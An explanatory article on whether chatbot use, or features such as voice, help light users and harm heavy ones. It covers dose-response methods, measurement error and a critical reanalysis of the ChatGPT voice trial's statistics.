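# Chatbot effects that reverse with the amount of use: the evidence and how to test for it

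## What it means for a chatbot's effect to change sign with use

People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for writing, advice and information, and companion chatbots such as Character.AI for company, role-play and emotional support. Studies conflict on how regular use affects mood, loneliness and contact with other people. One possible reason is that a chatbot, or a feature such as voice or a warm manner, helps people when they use it a little and harms them when they use it a lot.

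An effect that changes sign with use can mislead anyone who relies on a trial's average result. If a company tests a feature on a cross-section of its users and finds no average effect, the feature may still be helping most of them a little and harming some of them a lot.

### How an average comes out at zero

Suppose a company switches on a voice feature for a randomly chosen half of its users and gives all users a well-being questionnaire a month later. Heavy users are the top 20% by minutes of use in the month before the trial, and the rest are light users. Use is measured before the trial because the feature may change how long people talk. The feature raises well-being by 0.10 standard deviations among light users and lowers it by 0.40 among heavy users.

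A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. Researchers state effects in this unit because questionnaires run on different scales. If scores on a 100-point questionnaire have a standard deviation of 20, the light users gain 2 points and the heavy users lose 8. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.10 moves a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile, and a loss of 0.40 moves them down to about the 34th. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 306 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 others for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The light users' gain in the invented case is therefore realistic, and the heavy users' loss is four times as large.

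The company's analysts would normally report the average treatment effect, which is the mean difference in outcome between everyone treated and everyone untreated. Here it is

(0.80 × 0.10) + (0.20 × −0.40) = 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.

Zero is the correct estimate of how much mean well-being would change if the company gave the feature to all its users, but a feature that affected nobody would produce the same estimate. For this reason, Kallus (2022) argues in *What's the Harm?* that a change with no average effect does not deserve to be called harmless. Kallus instead studies the fraction negatively affected, which is the probability that an intervention makes a given person's outcome worse. Nobody can observe this fraction directly, because each person either gets the feature or does not, so Kallus derives upper and lower bounds on it. In the invented case, the fraction would be 20% if every heavy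 user was worse off and every light user was better off. It could also be higher or lower, because +0.10 and −0.40 are averages over people who differ.

The zero average also depends on the share of heavy users. If they made up 15% of all users, the average would be +0.025; at 25%, it would be −0.025. Two companies could release the same feature, with the same effect on each group, and get average effects of opposite sign because one had a larger share of heavy users.

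The average effect of chatbot use is not always near zero. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feeling rose, life satisfaction fell, and participants ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that people enjoyed the conversations. The result is evidence against the claim that chatbots relieve loneliness, but it doesn't establish whether the effect reverses with the amount of use. Some participants may have benefited, and we can't tell from a comparison between people who were and were not asked to talk to a chatbot every day what half or twice as much talking would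 have done.

### Three kinds of dose, and the curve

This research borrows the term "dose" from pharmacology for how much exposure a person gets. It covers three things. Amount of use is minutes, messages or sessions per day or week. Feature strength is how intensely the chatbot shows a trait, such as warmth, at a fixed amount of use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied feature strength by giving participants chatbots that sought a relationship with them to five different degrees. Length of exposure is how many weeks or months the use has gone on.

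Somebody who has talked to a chatbot for ten minutes a day since 2023 has a long exposure but a small amount of use, while a new user who talks for two hours a day has the opposite. Zhao and colleagues looked for moderation, meaning a difference in the size or sign of an effect between people or conditions. They found that stopping ChatGPT use reduced loneliness more in people with older accounts, but daily minutes made no detectable difference. If they had asked only about minutes, they might have concluded that past exposure was irrelevant. However, participants reported both figures themselves, and the study included no very light users because it admitted only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

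For any one kind of dose, the object of interest is the dose-response curve: the average outcome that would follow if everyone were given each dose in turn. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) has the standard notation,

m(a) = E[Yᵃ],

where a is a dose, Yᵃ is the outcome a person would have at that dose, and E stands for the average over the whole population. To find the height of the curve at 60 minutes a day, one imagines everybody at 60 minutes, including people who would never choose it, and averages their well-being. Then one does the same at 50 minutes, and so on. Each person has a curve of their own, and the population curve is the mean of these. If researchers assign the dose at random, as *Heterogeneous Responses to Continuous Treatments* (2024) explains, they can estimate the population curve by comparing average outcomes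 across the doses. A chart of well-being against the minutes people chose for themselves looks much the same on the page and is a different thing, because different people stand at each point along it.

A chatbot's effect changes sign with use if the chatbot is beneficial over one range of use and harmful over another, compared with a stated alternative. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a trial in which students messaged a chatbot, texted another student or kept a journal. Students felt less negative after messaging the chatbot than after journaling, but after two weeks only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Whether the chatbot helped therefore depends on the outcome and on what the student would otherwise have been doing.

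For a feature, the natural comparison is the same chatbot without it. Each version has its own dose-response curve, and the feature's effect at any amount of use is the gap between the two curves. The effect changes sign only if the curves cross. Both curves can slope downwards, so that more use is worse with or without the feature, while the version with the feature still has better outcomes at every amount of use.

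### Four claims that sound alike

Reports about heavy chatbot use tend to run together four statements that need different evidence. All the numbers in these examples are invented.

| Claim | Example | Sign reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier users are worse off | People who chat for an hour a day are lonelier than people who chat for five minutes | No |
| A feature's advantage shrinks with use | Voice beats text by 0.10 standard deviations at five minutes a day and by 0.02 at an hour | No |
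| The advantage turns into a disadvantage | Voice beats text by 0.10 at five minutes a day and trails it by 0.40 at an hour | Yes, over amount of use |
| The same person is helped at first and harmed later | At a steady 20 minutes a day, a user is less lonely in week 1 than without the chatbot, and lonelier in week 12 | Yes, over length of exposure |

The easiest of these claims to document is that heavier users are worse off, because a survey is enough to show it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found that people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, and that the link was stronger among those who used them more intensively. Because the study compared different people at a single point in time, its results fit equally well with chatbots harming heavy users and with unhappy people becoming heavy users.

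A shrinking advantage of one chatbot feature over another is often mistaken for a reversal. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the early advantages of voice over text in their ChatGPT trial "diminished at high usage levels". That finding alone does not show that voice ever became the worse choice. Statisticians have had separate names for the two cases since Gail and Simon's work in 1985. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) defines a quantitative interaction as one in which the effect differs in size between groups but keeps its sign, and a qualitative interaction as one in which the treatment benefits one group and harms another.

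Some initial scepticism about the qualitative kind, in which the effect reverses, is reasonable. It may be uncommon in medicine, according to *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects*, an article on clinical trials, whereas drugs that work better for some patients than for others are familiar. Reversals are also usually harder to detect, according to *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024), so they need a dedicated statistical test. It is unclear how far the medical experience applies to chatbots, because chatbot users set their own dose and nothing stops it rising, whereas a doctor sets a patient's dose and watches for side effects.

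The two genuine reversals call for different remedies. If using voice becomes harmful beyond half an hour a day, a daily limit could keep most of the benefit. If a steady 20 minutes a day is helpful in the first week but harmful by the twelfth, a 20-minute daily limit would not prevent the harm, and a two-week trial would measure only the benefit.

### Why the sign might change

The most direct explanation is that heavy chatbot use displaces human contact. Ten minutes a day with a chatbot may replace scrolling, while two hours a day are more likely to replace time with friends or family. Under this explanation, each conversation may remain just as beneficial, but the person gives up more to make time for it.

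Randomised evidence supports the idea that chatbot use displaces contact with other people. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, participants who went two weeks without AI assistants reported more in-person interactions than the control group (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (by 0.10), and the gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. Some described asking friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Most participants had been using ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so displacement does not seem to require treating the chatbot as a friend. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, found a similar pattern among Character.AI users over about 12 months. People more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and this accounted for most of the link between engagement and lower well-being.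 That study was observational, and 439 of its 1,182 participants stayed to the end. For displacement to explain a reversal, there would need to be a threshold below which use displaces nothing, and neither study identifies one.

Habituation happens over weeks, as the novelty of a warm or funny chatbot wears off. In the relationship-seeking trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap fell to 4 points over twenty sessions. Habituation alone can only reduce a benefit towards zero. The total effect becomes negative only if there is also a harm that does not fade, such as lost time with other people.

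Growing dependence could be one such harm. Psychologists distinguish liking an activity from wanting to continue it, and a person can keep returning to something they enjoy less and less. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and disclosed more personal matters to them. If that pattern is causal, using a chatbot for long enough increases how much a person uses it, and someone who began in the beneficial range drifts out of it.

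The remaining explanation is that people who use chatbots a lot may already differ from people who use them a little, without the chatbot changing anyone. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that those who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more. Increased use also predicted more loneliness on a single-question measure, and they urge caution because the analyses were exploratory. People also use chatbots for different purposes. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), turning to AI for emotional reasons explained more of the link between people's motives and their later problematic use than frequency of use did. Lonely users do not always fare worse, however. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional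 dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the positive association between AI companions and well-being was strongest among the loneliest.

Sorting of this kind can make a feature's effect appear to reverse with use even when the amount of use has no influence on the effect. If light users of the voice feature talk for 10 minutes a day and heavy users for 60, two explanations would fit the company's results. One is that the effect changes from positive to negative as use increases, in the same way for every user. The other is that the amount of use doesn't matter, and the feature helps one kind of person and hurts another kind, who talk more.

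| Effect of the feature on well-being, in standard deviations | One curve for everybody | Two kinds of people |
|---|---|---|
| Light users at their usual 10 minutes | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Heavy users at their usual 60 minutes | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Light users, if moved to 60 minutes | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Heavy users, if moved to 10 minutes | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Average with everybody at 10 minutes | +0.10 | 0 |
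| Average with everybody at 60 minutes | −0.40 | 0 |

The company sees only the top two rows, which are identical in both worlds. The bottom two rows give the feature's effect on the dose-response curve, which changes sign in the first world and is flat at zero in the second. Capping everyone at 10 minutes a day would raise the average effect from zero to a gain of 0.10 in the first world. In the second, the cap would have no effect, and a fifth of the users would still lose 0.40 at ten minutes a day.

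## Choosing and measuring the dose and the outcome

The first design decision is what to count as the dose. The company in the example sorted its users by minutes of use in the month before the trial. Counting messages or sessions instead would have put some different people in the heavy group and might have changed the estimated effects.

### Ways of counting use

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
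|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | Time that something else could have filled | What people talk about; researchers have to estimate it for text |
| Messages | Amount of back-and-forth | The length of each message; voice and text counts are not comparable |
| Sessions | How often a person turns to the chatbot | How long they stay; the count depends on how long a pause ends a session |
| Days of use | Regularity | The difference between two minutes a day and two hours |
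| Account age | The longest exposure a person can have had | Whether they used the account in between |
| Share of emotional conversations | What the chatbot is for | The total amount of use |

Minutes are the natural measure of dose if the concern is that chatbot use displaces other activities. Message counts are a poor substitute in any comparison of voice with text. As Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, people may type several questions into one message but ask them aloud one at a time.

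Minutes of use are hard to measure in text conversations. Software can add up the lengths of the audio clips in a voice conversation, but it has no record of how long somebody spent reading or composing. For the ChatGPT voice trial, Phang and colleagues estimated time from the gaps between messages. They counted a gap of up to a minute in full and any longer gap as 15 seconds, so four minutes spent reading an answer and writing a reply counted as 15 seconds. They applied the same rule to voice and text. It tended to underestimate the time when they checked it against voice recordings, and they expected long typed questions to lower the text estimates further.

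Recording use less completely for one type of chatbot than for another can make an effect seem to reverse when it doesn't. Suppose voice and text have the same dose-response curve: well-being rises by 0.01 standard deviations per minute up to 20 minutes a day and then falls at the same rate. The log records all the time people spend on voice but only half the time they spend on text. People with 8 recorded minutes of text have spent 16, so they gain 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for people with 8 minutes of voice. People with 18 recorded minutes of text have spent 36, so they gain 0.04, compared with 0.18 for voice. Text therefore seems better than voice for light users and worse for heavy users, even though equal amounts of the two have the same effect.

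Total minutes also don't show what people use the time for. Phang and colleagues had a language model label conversations for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or calling the chatbot a friend. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed any given sign, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. If only emotional use is harmful, a curve of outcome against total minutes will mix these few with people who talk just as long about cooking or code.

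A user can have a high share of emotional conversations but a small number of them. Someone with 2 emotional conversations out of 4 has a share of 50%, while someone with 20 out of 400 has a share of 5% but ten times as many emotional conversations. Long conversations also had more chances of a false positive, because a single message was enough to label the whole conversation. When the researchers corrected for length, the overall pattern remained, but the heaviest users' scores were relatively lower.

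Some studies combine several measures into one score. In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the intensity of Character.AI use with seven questions. Only one asks for daily minutes. Others ask how many chatbots a person can talk to about private matters, or whether they feel out of touch after a break from chatting. Answers to the seven questions correlate well, but nobody can convert the score into a daily limit. Feeling out of touch without the chatbot is also close to what a dependence questionnaire measures, so "intensity" and dependence will correlate partly because their questions overlap.

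### Logs and self-reports

Researchers can take these counts from logs or ask people for them, but the two sources agree only weakly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies...* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 comparisons from 44 studies of digital media use, most of them about phones. The average correlation between self-reported and logged use was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. In 49 comparisons of average amounts, only three self-reported averages were within 5% of the logged average, while 23 were too high and 23 too low. Questionnaires on problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25, so they cannot be used to measure the dose.

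The evidence on chatbots is thinner. *Most people rarely use AI, and dark personality traits predict who uses it more* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that compared people's estimates of their AI use with up to 90 days of their browsing history. The correlation was again moderate. In a master's thesis, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) found that the sessions per day and minutes per session reported by 24 people were similar to those in 24 donated ChatGPT histories. But Voncken did not link each person's answers to their own history. Since overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, the two groups could match even if most individuals were wrong. This matters because a dose-response curve needs the right dose for each person.

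People are less reliable when reporting how they use a chatbot and what for. Voncken's survey respondents reported paragraph-length prompts far more often, and one-liners much less often, than these appeared in the histories. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people, who underestimated how often they treated the chatbot as an authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. A self-reported share of personal or emotional use may therefore be too low.

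Self-reports and usage records can lead a study to different conclusions. Two weeks after the experiment by Zhao and colleagues ended, people who had given up AI assistants for two weeks reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the control group. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. Perhaps people who have recently abstained underestimate their use. The records covered only ChatGPT and only participants who volunteered them, so they do not establish that the self-reports were wrong.

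Logs have gaps too. The browsing histories that Dolan describes left out phone apps and every browser except Chrome. In the ChatGPT voice trial, participants used accounts that the researchers had created for them. About half had already been using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and the logs would have missed any use they continued on their own accounts. People who agree to donate logs may also differ from those who don't. In the Character.AI study, the 237 donors tended to have lower well-being and to disclose more to chatbots than those who declined. Logs are still the better source for the amount of use, preferably with a question about use of other chatbots.

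### How noise in the dose flattens a real curve

Suppose the company has no logs from before the trial, so it asks people whether they are heavy users. The feature's true effects are still +0.10 for light users and −0.40 for heavy users, and 20% of people are still heavy users. The share who say they are heavy users is also 20%, but some people put themselves in the wrong group at random.

| True heavy users among those who report heavy use | Effect among reported light users | Effect among reported heavy users |
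|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 50% | +0.04 | −0.15 |
| 25% | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| 20% (pure guessing) | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the correlation between true and reported heavy use is about 0.38, which matches the average Parry and colleagues found. Errors of that size shrink the estimates of both the benefit and the harm by more than 60%. A small trial could easily miss effects that appear so small, and the analysts would conclude that the feature affects nobody.

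For a straight line there is a standard formula. If reported minutes equal true minutes plus a random error unrelated to anything else, then

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of true minutes and E is the variance of the error. The fraction V / (V + E) is the square of the correlation between true and reported minutes. At a correlation of 0.38 it is 0.14, so the study would recover about a seventh of the true change per minute. A curve with a peak suffers too. People who report 30 minutes include some who spend 10 and some who spend 60, and averaging over them lowers the peak.

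Errors may also be systematic, which is harder to deal with. Parry and colleagues cite studies in which the accuracy of people's self-reports varied with how much they used a medium, and one in which it varied with their well-being. If lonely people overstate their minutes more than others do, self-reports will link heavy use to loneliness even when both groups chat equally long, and a larger sample will only make this false link look more certain.

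### The observed range

Researchers can estimate the curve only over the observed range, the doses that occur in the study. In the ChatGPT voice trial, Fang and colleagues asked participants to chat for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, ranging from 1.01 for the lightest user to 27.65 for the heaviest. The trial therefore provides no evidence about people who talk for hours a day. Fang and colleagues report in a revised abstract that the assigned conditions had no significant effects, but that finding isn't evidence that voice is harmless for such people.

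The maximum alone can overstate how much heavy use a study observed, because it may come from a single person. Most participants in the voice trial did little more than the required minimum. The top tenth by usage was about 98 of the 981 participants, or only about 11 in each of the nine conditions if spread evenly. A paper should report how many people there were at each level of use and in each condition, as well as the extremes.

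Studies also cover such different ranges of use that their results may not be comparable. In the Character.AI study, the average answer about daily time fell between the bands for 10–30 minutes and 31–60 minutes, so an ordinary participant may have chatted for as long as the heaviest participant in the ChatGPT trial. The Character.AI study's highest band, "more than 3 hours", groups someone who chats for three and a half hours with someone who chats for ten. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues had a 15-minute daily minimum, so it covers a largely different range of use from the voice trial, and both could be right even if their results seemed to disagree.

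### What the outcome questionnaires measure

A reversal on one outcome may not appear on another. The table lists the four outcomes from the ChatGPT voice trial, which the researchers scored by averaging each person's answers. It also lists the WHO-5, a common well-being index that the trial did not include.

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Scale | Average at first measurement in the voice trial |
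|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, 8-question version | Feeling lonely or isolated | 1–4, lower is better | 2.22 |
| Lubben social network scale, 6 questions | How many relatives and friends a person is in touch with, can confide in and can ask for help | 0–5, higher is better | 3.23 |
| WHO-5 | How often in the past two weeks a person felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life | 0–100, higher is better | Not used |
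| Emotional dependence | Distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it | 1–5, lower is better | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of life | 1–5, lower is better | 1.20 |

Small effects on these scales are hard to picture. The standard deviation of loneliness in the voice trial was 0.77 points, so an effect of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points. The average would shift by about that much if six in ten people each changed one of their eight answers by one step in the same direction.

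The Lubben scale counts the people in someone's social network but doesn't measure the hours spent with them. If chatbot use halves the time someone spends with each of five friends but they still see all five every month, the score may not change. Researchers studying displacement should therefore also ask about time, as Zhao and colleagues did in daily questionnaires.

Emotional dependence and problematic use leave almost no room to detect a benefit. Participants started near the bottom of both scales, even though Fang and colleagues took the first measurement after a week of chatting. Average problematic use could fall by at most 0.20 points but could rise by 3.80. A trial with only these two outcomes could therefore hardly detect a reversal, which requires a benefit at some amount of use. The scales also make little sense for people who don't use a chatbot, so they cannot show whether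 users are better or worse off than non-users.

### Mood after a session and loneliness after a month

Participants in the voice trial rated their feelings after each daily conversation and filled in the loneliness questionnaire at the start and end of the study. These two measures can give opposite results even when both are accurate, because a rating after a session reflects the conversation, while loneliness after a month also reflects what the person gave up to chat. For example, someone might chat for 20 minutes every evening, feel better until bedtime, and stop phoning a friend. All 28 ratings over four weeks could be favourable even as the friendship fades and the person becomes lonelier.

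Evidence from trials supports measuring loneliness and mood separately. In the trial with students, messaging a chatbot eased negative mood but not loneliness. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness but had no detectable effect on emotional state. The timing of measurement also mattered. The groups differed in their sense of competence and autonomy only at the follow-up two weeks after the experiment ended, so a study that stopped on the last day of abstinence would have missed the difference.

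Ratings collected after a session also come only from people who had one. People upset by the chatbot may stop using it and drop out of the data, and a control group without a chatbot has nothing to rate. Sending every participant the same questionnaire on the same days avoids both problems.

The number of questions in an outcome measure can matter too. Folk and Dunn linked increased chatbot use to later loneliness using a single question about emotional isolation. Increased use did not significantly predict lower scores on a broader measure of social connection. The results may differ because the measures cover different things, since a person can feel isolated for a while without losing any relationships. They may also differ because one answer fluctuates more than an average of several. Random error in the outcome makes the estimates less precise, although it does not flatten the curve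 as error in the dose does. A broad, stable measure, however, may change too slowly to show an effect within a few months. Researchers should choose the main outcome in advance so that they can't pick whichever measure gives the more striking result.

### A checklist for the protocol

The protocol should fix these six points before the first participant enrols. The examples are for the company's trial of its voice feature.

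| Point | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of dose | Amount of use, in minutes per day, voice and text together |
| Source of data | Logs from the four weeks before assignment, with the rule for estimating text minutes, plus a question about other chatbots |
| Observed range | Expected number of people in each band of daily use, and a minimum number below which the analysts draw no curve |
| Outcome | Loneliness on the eight-question UCLA scale; time spent with other people as a second outcome |
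| Time of measurement | Before assignment and after 4 and 12 weeks, on fixed days and not straight after a session |
| Comparison condition | The same chatbot without the voice feature |

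## When users set their own dose: the ChatGPT voice trial

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint announcement with the MIT Media Lab, reported a reversal in the ChatGPT voice trial. It linked voice to better well-being "when used briefly, but worse outcomes with prolonged daily use". That sentence was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Fang and colleagues, who ran the trial, have since revised their abstract, which now reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, including voice.

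### What the participants did

The 981 participants were adults in the United States, on average 40 years old, who agreed to chat with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes with three types of conversation. People in the text mode typed to ordinary ChatGPT, while people in the two voice modes could only speak to it. Hidden instructions made the neutral voice more professional and the engaging voice more responsive and expressive. Some participants could talk about anything they liked. Others got a new prompt each day, either personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or non-personal (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

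The instructions changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. A language model classified 47% of the chatbot's messages in text as containing empathetic responses, compared with 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral voice. If people fare worse with the neutral voice than with text, the cause may be its less empathetic wording rather than speech itself.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare versions of ChatGPT but can't show whether any of them is better or worse for people than no chatbot. Across all conditions, loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week on a four-point scale, but socialising also fell, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

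### What the first version reported

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues compared voice users with text users who spent the same average time per day chatting, adjusting for age, gender and each person's first score on the outcome. Voice users did better in this comparison. Those with the neutral voice scored 0.040 points lower on loneliness and 0.074 lower on emotional dependence, and those with the engaging voice scored 0.034 and 0.114 lower. Both groups also reported slightly less problematic use. The differences are small. The largest, for dependence with the engaging voice, is about 0.16 standard deviations, and the two for loneliness are about 0.05.

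People who chatted longer did worse on all four outcomes. Each extra standard deviation of daily minutes of use was associated with 0.034 points more loneliness, 0.106 more dependence, 0.040 more problematic use and 0.054 less socialising.

Fang and colleagues then added an interaction to the regression, a coefficient for how much the gap between voice and text changes as daily use rises. With the neutral voice, the advantage over text in problematic use faded among people who chatted longer, and socialising fell faster as use rose than it did with text. The engaging voice kept almost the same advantage at every amount of use. Of the eight interactions (two voices by four outcomes), only the neutral voice's interactions for problematic use and socialising were statistically significant, before any correction for multiple testing.

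The claim became firmer between the first abstract and the announcement. The abstract reported only a shrinking advantage for voice, but the body of the paper added that the positive effects "might diminish or become negative". The announcement omitted both the caution and the distinction between the two voices.

### Where the lines cross

Whether the first version's figures amount to a reversal depends on where the line for voice crosses the line for text. The regression gives the gap between the two as

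gap = b₁ + b₂ × z,

where z is a person's daily use, b₁ is the gap at average use and b₂ is the interaction. The gap is zero when

z = −b₁ / b₂.

For the neutral voice and problematic use, b₁ is −0.027 and b₂ is 0.028, so the lines cross at z = 0.96.

Fang and colleagues standardised daily use, so 0.96 means 0.96 standard deviations above the average of 5.32 minutes. Reading it as minutes would put the reversal below even the lightest user in the trial, who averaged 1.01 minutes a day. The confidence intervals the paper gives for differences in minutes imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 minutes, which puts the crossing point at 5.32 + 0.96 × 2.7, or about 7.9 minutes a day.

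The same calculation works for the other seven pairs of voice and outcome.

| Voice and outcome | Gap from text at average use (points) | Change in gap per standard deviation of minutes | Crossing point, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, loneliness | −0.039 | +0.011 | 15 |
| Neutral, socialising | +0.008 | −0.055 (significant) | 5.7 |
| Neutral, dependence | −0.072 | +0.026 | 13 |
| Neutral, problematic use | −0.027 | +0.028 (significant) | 7.9 |
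| Engaging, loneliness | −0.032 | +0.002 | About 50, outside the observed range |
| Engaging, socialising | +0.023 | −0.014 | 10 |
| Engaging, dependence | −0.111 | +0.005 | About 65, outside the observed range |
| Engaging, problematic use | −0.037 | +0.002 | About 55, outside the observed range |

Three of the eight crossing points are extrapolations, because they lie beyond the heaviest user's average. The other five lie in the observed range, but few participants can have chatted for close to 13 or 15 minutes a day.

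A crossing point also does not by itself show a reversal. Two straight lines always meet somewhere unless they are parallel, so the formula gives an answer even when the difference in slope is pure noise. The crossing point for the neutral voice and socialising falls close to average use because voice and text hardly differed there. The crossing points are also uncertain because the two coefficients used to calculate them are. If the errors in those coefficients are independent, the paper's standard errors put the crossing for problematic use between about 6 and 13 minutes a day. That range is too wide to help a company much in setting a usage limit, even if the comparison behind it were sound.

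### Why equal minutes do not mean equal people

The comparison isn't sound, because the researchers randomised the mode but participants decided how long to chat. The mode also influenced how long they chatted. Participants using text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice.

Minutes of use are therefore a post-treatment variable, meaning that they are measured after assignment and the treatment may have changed them. Randomisation made the text and voice groups alike, on average, at the start, but it doesn't make the text and voice users who chat for ten minutes a day alike, because some of those voice users would have stopped after four minutes if they had had to type.

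An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose voice has no effect on anyone's loneliness. A trial assigns 100 people to text and 100 to voice, all with a starting loneliness score of 2.2. In each group, 50 people have a good month, which lowers their score to 1.8, and 50 have a bad month, which raises it to 2.6. In the text group, 10 people in each set of 50 chat for ten minutes a day and the rest for four. The voice group would have done the same if they were typing, but 20 more of the people having a bad month chat for ten minutes instead of four, because it is easier to talk about a bad day than to type about it.

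| | Text | Voice | Apparent effect of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chatting 4 minutes a day | 40 good months, 40 bad | 40 good months, 20 bad | |
| Their average loneliness | 2.20 | 2.07 | −0.13 |
| People chatting 10 minutes a day | 10 good months, 10 bad | 10 good months, 30 bad | |
| Their average loneliness | 2.20 | 2.40 | +0.20 |
| Average loneliness of the whole group | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |

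Voice only moved 20 people from one row to another, but when we compare people with equal minutes, it seems to relieve loneliness in those who chat a little and worsen it in those who chat a lot. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, would not help here because everyone started with the same score. Comparing the whole groups, regardless of minutes, correctly shows an effect of zero.

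The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If voice had instead led 20 people who were having a good month to talk longer, it would have seemed harmful at four minutes and helpful at ten. Nobody knows which people talked longer because of voice in the real trial, so the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

Holding minutes constant also leaves out part of the effect a company would want to know about before releasing voice. If voice leads people to chat longer, and chatting longer makes them more dependent, that extra dependence is an effect of the feature. In the first version, people with the engaging voice chatted for 1.81 minutes a day longer than people with text, which is 0.67 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of extra time goes with 0.106 points more dependence, so the longer chats go with 0.07 points more. Leaving minutes out of the regression would thus cut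 the engaging voice's advantage from 0.114 points to about 0.04.

The results for types of conversation have the same weakness. When minutes of use were held equal, people given personal prompts ended up 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. Among heavier users, non-personal prompts were associated with greater dependence. But people who chose their own topics chatted longer, for 6.02 minutes a day, compared with 5.12 for personal prompts and 4.92 for non-personal ones.

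### What changed in the revision

The revised abstract's other main finding, besides the lack of significant effects, is that people who "voluntarily used the chatbot more" had worse outcomes in every condition. The abstract does not explain why the earlier voice results disappeared, but the tables in the first version suggest a reason.

A regression's degrees of freedom are, roughly, the number of independent observations minus the number of coefficients it estimates. The first version's main regression had 981 people and nine coefficients, so it should have had 972 degrees of freedom. The table lists 4,896, which is five times 981, minus nine. Participants filled in the loneliness questionnaire five times, and the regression appears to have counted each person as five people. The table of interactions lists 978 degrees of freedom, but its other statistics fit only a figure close to 4,894,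 so the same thing probably happened there.

Counting each person five times doesn't change the estimates, but it makes them look more precise than they are. The standard errors are too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and correcting them changes many of the conclusions.

| Result in the first version | Estimate (points) | Standard error as printed | Standard error × 2.2 | Still significant? |
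|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, less loneliness | −0.040 | 0.014 | 0.031 | No |
| Engaging voice, less loneliness | −0.034 | 0.014 | 0.031 | No |
| Engaging voice, less dependence | −0.114 | 0.020 | 0.045 | Yes |
| Neutral voice, problematic use rises faster with minutes | +0.028 | 0.009 | 0.020 | No |
| Neutral voice, socialising falls faster with minutes | −0.055 | 0.018 | 0.040 | No |
| Longer daily use, more loneliness | +0.034 | 0.006 | 0.013 | Yes |
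| Longer daily use, more dependence | +0.106 | 0.009 | 0.020 | Yes |

With the larger standard errors, neither of the interactions behind the claimed reversal is still statistically significant, and the data no longer rule out any amount of use as the point where the lines for problematic use cross. The links between longer use and worse outcomes remain. So does the engaging voice's advantage in dependence, but it mostly disappears when minutes of use are left out of the model.

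The appendix to the first version already included a regression that correctly treated repeated questionnaires as several answers from one person. In that regression, neither voice differed significantly from text on any of the four outcomes, and longer daily use was associated with worse scores on all four. The revised abstract states essentially the same conclusion. However, the regression also held minutes of use constant, so it still had the bias that comes from comparing different kinds of people.

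### When heavier users do better

The revised abstract also reports that people who used the chatbot more did worse. This second finding is no stronger as evidence about the effect of use, because people may chat more when they feel worse. Adjusting for the first loneliness score doesn't rule this out, since someone may start feeling worse after that score is taken.

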